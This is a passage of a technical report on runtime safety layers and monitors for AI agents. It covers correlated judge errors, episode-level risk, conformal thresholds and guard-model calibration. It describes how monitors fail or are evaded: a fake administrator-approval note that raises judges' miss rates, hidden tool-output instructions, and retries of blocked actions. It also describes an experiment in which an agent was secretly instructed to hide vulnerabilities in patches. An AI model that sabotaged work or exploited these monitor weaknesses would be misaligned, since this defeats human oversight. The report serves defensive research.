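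A published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per turn, per run or over some other unit. *AgentForesight* (2026), which describes a system that watches teams of agents for mistakes as they work, reports false alarms on 4 of 169 safe runs, or 2.4% per run. One of those runs had 15 turns. If the rate were instead 2.4% per turn, and false alarms were independent, about 30% of runs that long would have at least one.

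Keeping the episode-level false-alarm rate low makes a monitor miss more dangers, because more opportunities for a false alarm require a higher threshold. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents, with up to ten attempts at each task and a limit of 5% on the share of tasks with a false alarm. With one attempt per task, a monitor that read the agent's visible history caught 5 of the 14 tasks in which an attack succeeded. With ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. The drop is large, but the numbers are small and the two sets of tasks differ, so this isn't a clean measurement of the higher threshold's effect.

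### When the steps are not independent

An agent that has misread a request may propose several bad commands, and a layer that misses one of them will probably miss the next. Gao gives bounds that hold however such errors depend on each other. If each of n opportunities has a chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one lies between p and np (or 1, if np exceeds 1). With a 5% rate and ten opportunities, the chance is between 5% and 50%.

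The same bounds put the risk of a missed danger in the 500-action episode between 0.017% and 8.5%. The figure for independent steps, 8%, is almost at the top of this range. When missed dangers are rare, then, assuming independence can't understate the episode risk by much, provided q and b are right. It can overstate it enormously. (The upper bound also lets an operator split a limit on episode risk over the steps, which some conformal methods do.)

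Suppose that dangerous actions come only in bursts of 50, and that one episode in 100 contains a burst. The base rate is still one in 1,000. Even if the layer misses each action in a burst independently, with a 17% chance, it will almost certainly miss at least one of the 50. At least one dangerous action therefore gets through in 1% of episodes instead of 8%, but the figure would also be 1% without the layer. The layer blocks the same share of dangerous actions as before, but it fully protects almost none of the episodes that contain a burst. It does cut the number of dangerous actions that run in such an episode from 50 to about 8. This helps if each action does separate damage, but it helps little if the first one does most of the damage, for example by deleting the database.

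The action-level rates don't distinguish these two situations, so someone has to record which actions belong to the same episode and count the episodes that went wrong.

### What else the action-level rates leave out

The accuracy of the bounds depends on the rates used to calculate them, and a miss rate measured on short test runs may be too low for long ones. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) analyses 1,091 errors by a guard model that checks whether agents follow a policy. About 90% of the errors were misses, and the error rate was higher on runs of more than nine steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge an agent's individual steps. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' ability to find the first error fell more than their accuracy on steps in general. This matters because the first error is often the one a safety layer most needs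 to stop.

Some dangers arise only from a combination of actions. Reading a confidential file can be fine, and so can sending an email, but doing one after the other may leak the file. *TRACE* (2026), which studies safety checks on long agent runs, found that misses came mostly from risks of this kind, such as an instruction hidden in a tool's output that later changes where the agent sends information. The miss rate per action is hard to define in such cases.

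Blocking also changes what the agent does next. A blocked agent might try other versions of the same dangerous action, up to three attempts in all. If the layer's miss rate is 17% per attempt and the attempts are independent, the agent has a 43% chance of getting one through. If the layer gives every version the same verdict, the chance stays at 17%. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves the general point with two invented systems. Their agents behave identically when no layer is present, and their estimators have the same error rates. After a block, one agent stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation. The two systems therefore can't be distinguished using data from runs without the layer, however much is collected.

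### Two checks on the same action

Designers often respond to a high miss rate by adding a second layer, so that an action runs only if both layers allow it. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both, the same as with one layer. If they never miss the same action, no dangerous action gets through.

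For m layers with miss rates b₁, …, b_m, *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the bounds that hold under any dependence:

max(0, b₁ + … + b_m − m + 1) ≤ share missed by all ≤ the smallest bᵢ

The combined false-block rate lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of the individual rates. Two layers that each stop 5% of harmless actions will together stop between 5% and 10%. The more their false blocks overlap, the fewer harmless actions they stop in total. Overlapping misses, however, are harmful because they let more hazardous actions through.

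Where a pair of layers falls within the bounds depends on the correlation φ between their misses:

share missed by both = b₁b₂ + φ√(b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of hazards, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.43 therefore raises this share from 1% to 4.9%. If each layer misses 1%, the same correlation gives about 0.44%, which is 44 times the 0.01% expected from independent errors. So for a given positive correlation, multiplying the miss rates underestimates the share that both layers miss by a larger factor when each layer misses less.

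Two layers' errors can be correlated even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose a fifth of dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and each layer misses half of those and none of the others, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors on the hard actions are independent, both layers miss a quarter of them. That is 5% of all dangerous actions, five times the 1% we would get by multiplying the overall miss rates.

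### The argument for defence in depth

The case for stacking layers goes by the name of defence in depth, and for safety layers it runs roughly like this:

1. Every layer misses some dangerous actions.
2. A dangerous action runs only if every layer misses it.
3. Whether one layer misses an action tells us nothing about whether the others will.
4. So the share that gets through is the product of the miss rates, which is very small.

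Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of combining protections depends on whether they fail independently. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The same arithmetic applies to runtime checks, though Dung and Mai study methods for making AI systems safe in the first place, such as training on human feedback. They tentatively conclude that many of these methods share failure conditions.

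Every layer misses some dangerous actions, but whether an action must get past all the layers before it runs depends on how they are combined. In the two-threshold design that Kramár and colleagues describe, a low-compute estimator passes the lowest-scoring actions without consulting the second model, which uses more compute. If the estimator scores 5% of dangerous actions low enough to pass this way, at least 5% get through, however good the second model is. A panel that decides by majority vote also lets a dangerous action through when most of its members miss it, even if the others catch it.

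The assumption that checks fail independently has a long record of being contradicted by tests. Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

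### How often language models err together

Language models also share a good deal, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. But an allow-or-block decision has only one wrong answer, so for a safety layer we need to know how often models are wrong on the same cases, which these figures don't measure.

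Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that for nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

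9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, unless the new judges are less correlated. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. I expect clearer cases to give a somewhat different figure.

The newest models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time on a general test set, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On safety comparisons the correlation was 0.60. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07 on the general set. But the small models were much less accurate,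 and a majority vote among a mixed panel of eleven models was slightly less accurate than a vote among the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested five checks on the same 560 dangerous agent actions. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a rule layer that compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The table shows the results for two of the judges and the rule layer, with the episode risk they would imply at a base rate of one in 1,000 over 500 independent actions.

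| Checks | Expected miss rate if independent | Measured miss rate | Implied episode risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

When one of these judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. Using judges from different companies made little difference. The rule layer alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, slightly more than either judge alone, but pairing it with a judge worked much better than pairing two judges because it missed different actions.

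These figures count an escalation to a person as a catch. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if people would have stopped all 47 and 9.8% if they would have stopped none.

Yang found no detectable correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but the data were too limited to establish independence. Even an independent layer can be of little use. On 87 actions from areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud credentials, the rule layer missed 53%. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every check missed most cases, and the rule layer's errors overlapped with the judges' considerably more than before. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, which an operator looking only at that layer's score would have counted as progress, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

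It is unclear how much of the judges' overlap comes from shared blind spots and how much from hard cases. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure of difficulty. Knowing the split would help in choosing a second layer, but the joint miss rate is the same either way.

The agent itself can share blind spots with the layer that checks it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) raises this problem for robots whose controller and guardrail both rely on large pretrained models. In the branch-deletion case, a judge built on the same model as the agent might interpret "old branches" the same way and approve the command. In the episode formula, b is the miss rate on the dangerous actions this agent proposes. If the agent and judge misunderstand the same requests, b could be well above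 the miss rate measured on a general test set, and the 8% would be too low.

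## What conformal prediction guarantees, and under which assumptions

A measured miss rate may not hold for the actions an agent later proposes. With conformal methods, the operator first chooses a limit, such as a miss rate of 5%, and then uses held-out cases to find a threshold that keeps the expected error within it. This works with any estimator, calibrated or not, but it depends on assumptions about the held-out cases. Readers can also easily mistake a limit on one kind of error for a limit on another.

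### Setting a threshold by rank

Statisticians devised conformal prediction to put ranges around predictions, but the same argument can set a threshold. Suppose an operator has 99 dangerous actions that were not used to train the estimator. (The method is called "split" conformal prediction because it keeps the training and calibration cases separate.) The operator scores the 99 actions and sorts the scores. If these actions and a new dangerous action are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and has a 5% chance of being one of the five lowest. So a layer that blocks every action scoring at least as high as the fifth-lowest held-out action has an expected miss rate of at most 5%.

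To keep the expected miss rate at or below a limit of ε, the operator takes the scores of N dangerous actions and sets the blocking threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down. With 50 actions and a limit of 10%, k is 5, and the expected miss rate is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. With 50 actions and a limit of 1%, k is zero, so no score can serve as the threshold and the layer has to block everything.

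Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used this reasoning to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a safe sideways acceleration. They simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft properties until they had 50 unsafe runs, and set the warning threshold from those. Over ten such sets of 50 runs, their monitor's average miss rate on new flights stayed below the limit across the range they tested. (They used full conformal prediction, a variant in which the same cases can serve for both training and calibration.)

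### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal risk control extends the argument from misses to any loss between 0 and 1 that never falls when the threshold rises. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Their hazard estimator scores each proposed action in light of the user's goal and the current screen. An action has a loss of 1 if it is harmful and the layer lets it run, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The operator then chooses the threshold as follows:

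1. Take n labelled actions that played no part in training.
2. For a candidate threshold τ, add up the losses. Here that means counting the harmful actions that would run.
3. Add 1 to the total and divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the largest τ for which the result is no more than the limit α.

In symbols, τ must satisfy

[L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 99, the denominator is 100. A limit of 5% allows a total loss of 4, so the operator takes the largest threshold that lets no more than four of the harmful calibration actions run. A limit of 1% allows a total loss of zero, so the threshold has to be below the score of every harmful calibration action. A single harmful action with an unusually low score, or a harmless one mislabeled as harmful, then determines how strict the layer is.

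With 98 cases, no threshold can meet a limit of 1%, because even a total loss of zero gives 1/99, or about 1.01%. The layer must therefore block everything, however good its scores are. In general, a limit of α requires at least 1/α − 1 cases.

The added 1 stands for the loss of the new action, which isn't known yet but can't exceed 1. Suppose the operator did know it and chose the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 actions is at most α. That ideal threshold doesn't depend on the order of the actions, so if they are exchangeable, the new action's expected loss equals the average, which is at most α. The real rule counts the new action's loss as 1, so its threshold is never higher than the ideal one, and a lower threshold can't increase the loss. Feng and colleagues' proof skips a step, because it treats the new action as interchangeable with the others even though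 only the others were used to choose the threshold. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping agents before they leak data, gives a complete proof.

With a limit of 5% and 1,075 held-out actions, CORA's rule set a threshold of 0.952. The layer ran 89.95% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were harmful and ran. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 ran slightly fewer actions (85.8% to 89.0%) and fewer harmful ones (0.56% to 1.86% of all actions). This is expected because the rule gives the most permissive threshold that fits the limit, not the safest one.

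CORA sends blocked actions to a second model, which recommends aborting, asking the user or having the agent reconsider. In a test with this model at the same threshold, harmful actions that ran made up 5.67% of the total, which is above the limit. The share of actions that ran also rose, to 93.30%, so the second model probably let some blocked actions through. The conformal guarantee covers only the decision at the threshold, not what another component later does with a blocked action.

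### Why the scores need not be calibrated

The proof does not assume that scores are probabilities, because the rule uses them only to rank actions and counts harm directly from the labels.

Suppose the invented estimator's 1,000 actions from the start of the report are the calibration set and the limit is 5%. Running only the low group, which has 24 dangerous actions, gives (24 + 1)/1,001, or 2.5%, which is within the limit. Adding the middle group, which has another 36, raises this to 6.1%, which is too high. The layer therefore blocks the middle and high groups, which contain 11.8% of the harmless actions. Recalibrating the scores doesn't change this result, because their order stays the same.

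The perfectly calibrated estimator scores every action 0.12, so the layer can only run every action or none. Running them all would give a rate of 12.1%, which is over the limit, so the layer runs none and blocks all 880 harmless actions. With a conformal threshold, a poor ranking causes needless blocks but does not break the limit.

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of harmless runs that the layer must stop. Suppose that a quarter of an agent's runs would leak private data and that the estimator can't tell them from the rest. To keep completed leaks to 10% of all runs, the layer can let at most 40% of the leaks through, so it must also stop at least 60% of the harmless runs. They then built a test with 80 leaks and 240 harmless lookalikes, such as a run that reads a private file and later emails an unrelated public one. At a limit of 10%, all their conformal gates stopped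 every leak. But the gate whose estimator used only the current action also stopped two thirds of the harmless runs, the one that used the whole history stopped a third, and the one that used the earlier records connected to the current action stopped none.

Feng and colleagues found that CORA's threshold fell when its scores got worse. CORA normally fixes the user's goal at the start so that text on the screen can't replace it. Without that protection, the estimator gave low scores to many more harmful actions, and the rule lowered the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378. The rate of executed harmful actions rose to 4.19%, still within the 5% limit.

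### Two losses that sound alike

CORA's loss is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. Suppose only 0.5% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the limit is 1%. A calibration set of 999 actions would contain about five harmful ones, and running all of them gives (5 + 1)/1,000, or 0.6%, which is below the limit. The rule therefore chooses the highest threshold, and the layer stays within its limit while allowing every action and missing 100% of the harmful ones.

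Feng and colleagues note that harmful actions are rare in ordinary use, so a 5% limit of this kind would probably do little to restrain a working agent. The limit's practical meaning depends on how many harmful cases the calibration set contains. They also say a 1% limit means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposals, including those the layer blocks. If the layer ran only a tenth of the proposals, one in ten of the actions that ran could be harmful under that limit.

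The alternative is to limit the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the safety layer allows. A layer that allows everything has a miss rate of 100%, whatever the base rate. A low rate of executed harm doesn't imply a low miss rate. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark for phone agents, CORA missed 23.5% of the harmful cases and flagged 53.9% of the safe ones.

*What Can Be Enforced?* and Feldman and colleagues both limit the miss rate by calibrating only on dangerous cases. This removes the dependence on the base rate but makes data much harder to get. A 1% limit requires calibrating on at least 99 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator would have to label about 99,000 ordinary actions to find that many. When *What Can Be Enforced?* split 35 violations in half for calibration and testing, neither half had the 19 needed for a 5% limit, and all 23 judges blocked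 everything.

Operators can get more dangerous cases by staging attacks, but these may not be exchangeable with the agent's own mistakes.

### From single actions to whole episodes

*What Can Be Enforced?* offers two ways to turn a conformal threshold into a guarantee for a whole episode. With the step certificate, the operator calibrates the miss rate per action to δ/H to keep the chance of at least one missed danger over H actions below δ. The steps don't have to be independent, because the certificate relies on the upper bound given earlier for dependent errors.

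For a limit of 5% over 500 actions, the miss rate has to be at most 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 dangerous calibration cases. The requirement is this strict because the certificate assumes nothing about the base rate, so it has to hold even if every action in an episode is dangerous. An operator who knew that only one action in 1,000 is dangerous could accept a miss rate of 10%, a thousand times higher, since 500 × 0.001 × 0.10 is 5%. But the guarantee would then depend on the estimate of the base rate.

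The episode certificate treats a whole episode as one case, with a loss of 1 if the layer lets any dangerous action run. No division by H is needed, and the actions within an episode can depend on each other in any way. A limit of 5% requires only 19 episodes. However, the episodes themselves must be exchangeable, so test episodes of ten actions cannot support a guarantee about working episodes of 500.

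The base-rate problem applies here too, because the average includes episodes without any danger. In the earlier example of dangers that come in bursts, only one episode in 100 contained any danger, so a layer that allows everything would satisfy an episode limit of 5%.

### Why rates per executed step mislead

Yu and colleagues also calibrate on whole episodes, and they argue against measuring harm per executed step. Labels on single actions can miss a leak that takes several steps, as when an agent copies a field from a private certificate into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Even when the labels are right, the harm rate per step can be low while many episodes do harm. If every episode has 20 actions and 30% of episodes end in a leak, the rate per step is at most 1/20 in any episode, which satisfies a limit of 5% per step.

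The test used 984 logged episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models in AgentDojo, a benchmark of hijacked agents. Each of the repeated trials used half the episodes for calibration and half for testing. For Qwen2.5, calibrating the per-step rate to a limit of 5% gave a measured per-step rate of 2.7%, but harm still occurred in 13.3% of episodes, the same as with no safety layer. Calibrating on episodes instead reduced the share of episodes with harm to about 3.5%.

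The comparison is imperfect because the estimator in the per-step version saw only the current action. That version is also Yu and colleagues' own stand-in for step-level methods, not a test of CORA. But the gap between 2.7% and 13.3% comes from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on which estimator they used.

To meet the 5% episode limit, the layer had to stop about half of Qwen2.5's episodes and 99% of Qwen3's. Qwen3 did harm in 22.5% of episodes without a layer, so there was more to stop. On AgentDojo, giving the estimator randomly selected earlier records worked about as well as giving it the connected ones. Connected records had a clear advantage only in the artificial leak tests.

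The guarantee also assumes that the layer ends the run, or hands it to a person, at the first blocked action. Up to that point, a replayed episode matches what would have happened live. To calibrate a layer that instead returns the refusal to the agent, as Claude Code's does, an operator needs episodes collected with the layer switched on.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a related problem for agents that look things up before they answer. Such an agent can retrieve the wrong document and still give an answer that looks fine. If the safety layer scores only the final answer, calibration can limit the failures visible in that answer but not those hidden in earlier steps. The paper therefore combines the scores of all the steps and calibrates the decision to accept the run or intervene.

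### What exchangeability rules out

Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable if they come from the same process in no particular order. A new version of the agent, a new tool or a new group of users can break exchangeability. Monitors have exceeded their false-alarm limits when researchers applied them to other data.

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, and an attacker who adapts to the layer deliberately breaks that assumption. *What Can Be Enforced?* shows that if an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η after calibration, the step certificate's bound on the episode risk rises from δ to δ + Hη, where H is the number of actions. Over 500 actions, an increase of 0.2 percentage points brings the bound to 100%, which guarantees nothing. In the paper's own attack, adding a 16-token note about prior approval from an administrator raised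 the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5.

The operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating to δ/H − η, but only if η has a proven upper limit below δ/H. Testing particular attacks can't prove such a limit, because an untested attack may be stronger.

### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A miss rate of 5% can be an average of very different rates. Suppose 95% of dangerous actions are crude attacks and 5% are destructive database commands. Conformal calibration with a 5% target would accept a layer that catches every attack and misses every database command, because its overall miss rate is exactly 5%.

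Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee a limit on the miss rate in every context separately. If a context is rare enough, such as one particular command on one particular server, a calibration set will almost certainly contain no example of it. The layer will then behave the same way whether actions in that context are harmless or dangerous. To keep the miss rate below 5% if they are dangerous, it has to block them at least 95% of the time, so it must block them that often even if they are harmless. The same reasoning applies to every rare context, so the layer ends up blocking nearly everything.

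An operator can get separate guarantees for a few broad groups, such as file edits, database commands and outgoing messages, by calibrating on each one separately, provided the groups are fixed beforehand. Each group needs its own dangerous cases, at least 19 to limit the miss rate to 5% and 99 to limit it to 1%, so ten groups at 1% would need at least 990. Each guarantee is an average over the group, so the miss rate in a subgroup can still exceed the limit.

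### How many cases are enough

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, and an operator has just one. With 99 independent dangerous cases and a limit of 5%, the expected miss rate is 5%, but there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is higher. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that particular batches of episodes can exceed their episode limit.

An operator who wants confidence in one particular threshold needs more cases. If the threshold's true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 59 independent harmless cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 cases it would be 5.1%. The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases to certify a false-alarm limit of 5% with 95% confidence, and 59 is enough only if none of them sets off an alarm. If one does, the minimum rises to 93. The same numbers apply to misses among dangerous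 cases.

| Limit on the error rate | Fewest cases for a guarantee on average | Fewest cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The last row is the miss rate that the step certificate demands for an episode of 500 actions.

The calibration cases have to be separate. Sixty actions from three episodes may amount to little more than three cases, because errors tend to cluster within an episode. Feng and colleagues partly address this by keeping each episode, and all episodes built from the same task template, on one side of the split between calibration and testing. This prevents near-copies from inflating the test results, but related actions are still not independent.

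### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the mix of contexts changes, an operator can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new mix. In weighted conformal prediction, each case counts in proportion to how common its context is in use, divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Feng and colleagues do this by phone app. With weights wᵢ and a largest weight w_max, their rule becomes

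[w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + w_max] / [w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max] ≤ α

Suppose 90 of 99 calibration actions come from a messaging app and 9 from a banking app, but the agent now spends half its time in each. Each messaging case gets a weight of 0.55 and each banking case a weight of 5.5. The weights add up to 99, so even with no losses the left side is 5.5/104.5, or 5.3%. At a limit of 5%, the layer has to block everything. Before the change, it could have let four harmful actions run with the same 99 cases.

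The method works only if the operator knows the weights, every context in the new mix appears in the calibration set, and the relation between scores and harm within each context stays the same. Reweighting doesn't help if the banking app changes its payment screen. Feng and colleagues so present their weighted rule as a precaution and don't claim that it restores the exact guarantee.

Opoku and Banahene weight past runs by their similarity to current ones, and report an effective sample size so that operators can see how little relevant evidence remains. For weights w₁, …, wₙ, this size is (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is about 33 for the 99 phone actions. Their bound also includes a margin for drift that the weights don't remove. In one test after the data had shifted, the estimated margin had a median of 67.5 percentage points, against a limit of 8%, so the bound gave no useful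 assurance. Only 0.3% of all runs failed after the layer accepted them, but the layer had intervened in 97.7% of runs.

Another test used a working agent that retrieved passages and used a simple counting tool, without a language model. After the shift, calibrating on the final answer let failed runs through on 35.5% of tasks, compared with 22.9% when calibrating on whole runs without weights. The full method kept this to 5.5% by intervening on 86.4% of tasks. Most of the runs were failing, so many of those interventions were justified, but an agent that needs intervention this often does very little work on its own.

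### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability and corrects itself as results come in. It keeps a working limit αₜ, which it uses to set the threshold, and changes it after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the working limit by 0.0095 and a correct decision raises it by 0.0005, so 19 correct decisions offset one error. The long-run error rate therefore can't stay above 5%, even if the data change constantly, provided the layer blocks everything whenever the working limit falls to zero.

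This works only if someone finds out soon after each decision whether it was an error. That is realistic for a weather forecast but often not for an agent. A data leak may be discovered months later or never, and until then the decision that allowed it counts as correct and loosens the threshold. If the limit is on the miss rate, someone also has to determine which blocked actions were dangerous.

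Conformal decision theory applies the same kind of feedback directly to decisions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use it to let weaker models restrain a stronger agent. The agent proposes several actions and rates their usefulness. The weaker models score each one, and an action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for a safe fallback. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, and then updates λ, its level of caution:

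λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the loss from the action just taken and η is again a step size, not the attacker's advantage from before. Let λ̄ be the level of caution at which the system always picks the fallback. Over the first T actions, the average loss is then at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chooses. It requires a fallback that never does harm, a loss observed after each action, and weaker models whose scores always distinguish the other actions from the fallback. If the observations arrive up to D actions late, the bound grows by D/T.

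Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch in ten calls. With limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the system chose a vulnerable patch for 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of issues. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through another run, the rate stayed within about two percentage points of the limit.

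The control is impressive, but meeting a limit doesn't guarantee a good trade-off. With the limit at 5%, the system solved 14.3% of the issues, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the fallback patch. That is about seven more solved issues in exchange for 15 vulnerabilities. The system also learned of each mistake immediately, because the experimenters knew which patches they had sabotaged.

### What a long-run average permits

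The extra term in the bound shrinks as T grows, but it allows for actual harms. Suppose λ starts at 0, the system always picks the fallback once λ reaches 3, the step size is 0.3 and the limit is 1%. The bound then allows 3/0.3 + 1 = 11 harms on top of the 1%, or 21 in the first 1,000 actions. The first 11 can be consecutive, because each raises λ by only 0.297. In one of Overman and Bayati's tests, on a text-based game with moral choices, the violation rate after 100 steps was 6.2% against a limit of 5%. They attribute the excess to this start-up period.

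The allowance remains after the start. Every harmless action lowers λ by 0.003, so 1,000 of them undo nearly all the caution that the eleven harms produced. Another ten harms could then occur in a row, and the long-run average would still be within the guarantee. A larger step size shortens these runs of harm, but it also makes the added caution wear off sooner.

The method may provide no protection against harms rarer than the limit. If an agent would destroy a database once in 1,000 actions and the limit is 1%, λ falls more between disasters than it rises after each one. In the version that Overman and Bayati used for the software issues, λ would fall to zero and mostly stay there, leaving the weaker models with almost no influence. A limit below one in 1,000 would avoid this, but the system would still become more cautious only after a database had been destroyed. Overman and Bayati consider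 the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

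## Calibration of guard models measured on fixed test sets

A conformal threshold works with any scores, calibrated or not. But many safety layers compare a guard model's score with a fixed threshold such as 0.5, and for these layers it matters whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. Most of the evidence on this comes from fixed test sets, which are collections of texts already labelled safe or unsafe.

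### Nine guard models from 2024 and earlier

In the first broad study, Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on twelve public datasets and computed each probability from the logits of the two label words, as described earlier. All nine classified chatbots' responses, and six also classified users' prompts. None of the tests involved an agent's actions.

The guard models with the lowest average ECE were WildGuard for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge for responses, at 11.4%. But ECE varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on its best set and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests, so it must have confidently labelled a large share of those requests safe.

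Miscalibrated guard models were usually overconfident. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90% (a harm score below 0.1 or above 0.9), but the verdicts were right less often than this confidence implied.

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. On these, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that the guard flags.) An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels, because confidence never exceeds 100%. If both figures describe the same cases, at least 21.5 of the 34.9 percentage points must come from labels that were right more often than their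 confidence implied, so WildGuard was mostly underconfident on jailbreaks. A layer that blocked only at scores above 0.9 could let through many attacks that WildGuard had labelled correctly.

The ECE also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. On replies to jailbreaks, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% when the chatbot was Qwen and 37.3% when it was Koala.

### Two attempts at repair

Temperature scaling needs labelled cases, and an operator may have none from the right source. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and used it on every other dataset. For responses, this lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards by between 0.5 and 3.3 points. For prompts, the averages overstate the method's benefit because they include XSTest, on which the temperature was fitted. The original Llama Guard's average fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, and XSTest alone accounted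 for nearly three quarters of that fall.

The other method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled cases. The operator gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probability it assigns to each label. For each real input, the operator then divides each label's probability by the one recorded for the blank input, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is meant to cancel any default bias towards "safe" or "unsafe".

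| Guard | Task | ECE before | With temperature scaling | With contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Responses | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| WildGuard | Responses | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | Responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

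Contextual calibration improved calibration for five of the six guards on prompts, mostly by a little, but worsened it for seven of the nine on responses. WildGuard's results on prompts show how the method can fail. When the input is a single space, WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability to "safe", so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199. A harm score of 0.01 becomes 0.67. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the ECE fell to 0.1% because a guard that confidently labels everything unsafe is always right on them. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains harmless text, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

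Neither method brought any guard's average below 11.4%, which MD-Judge had reached with no correction at all.

### Guards from 2025 and 2026 on chat text

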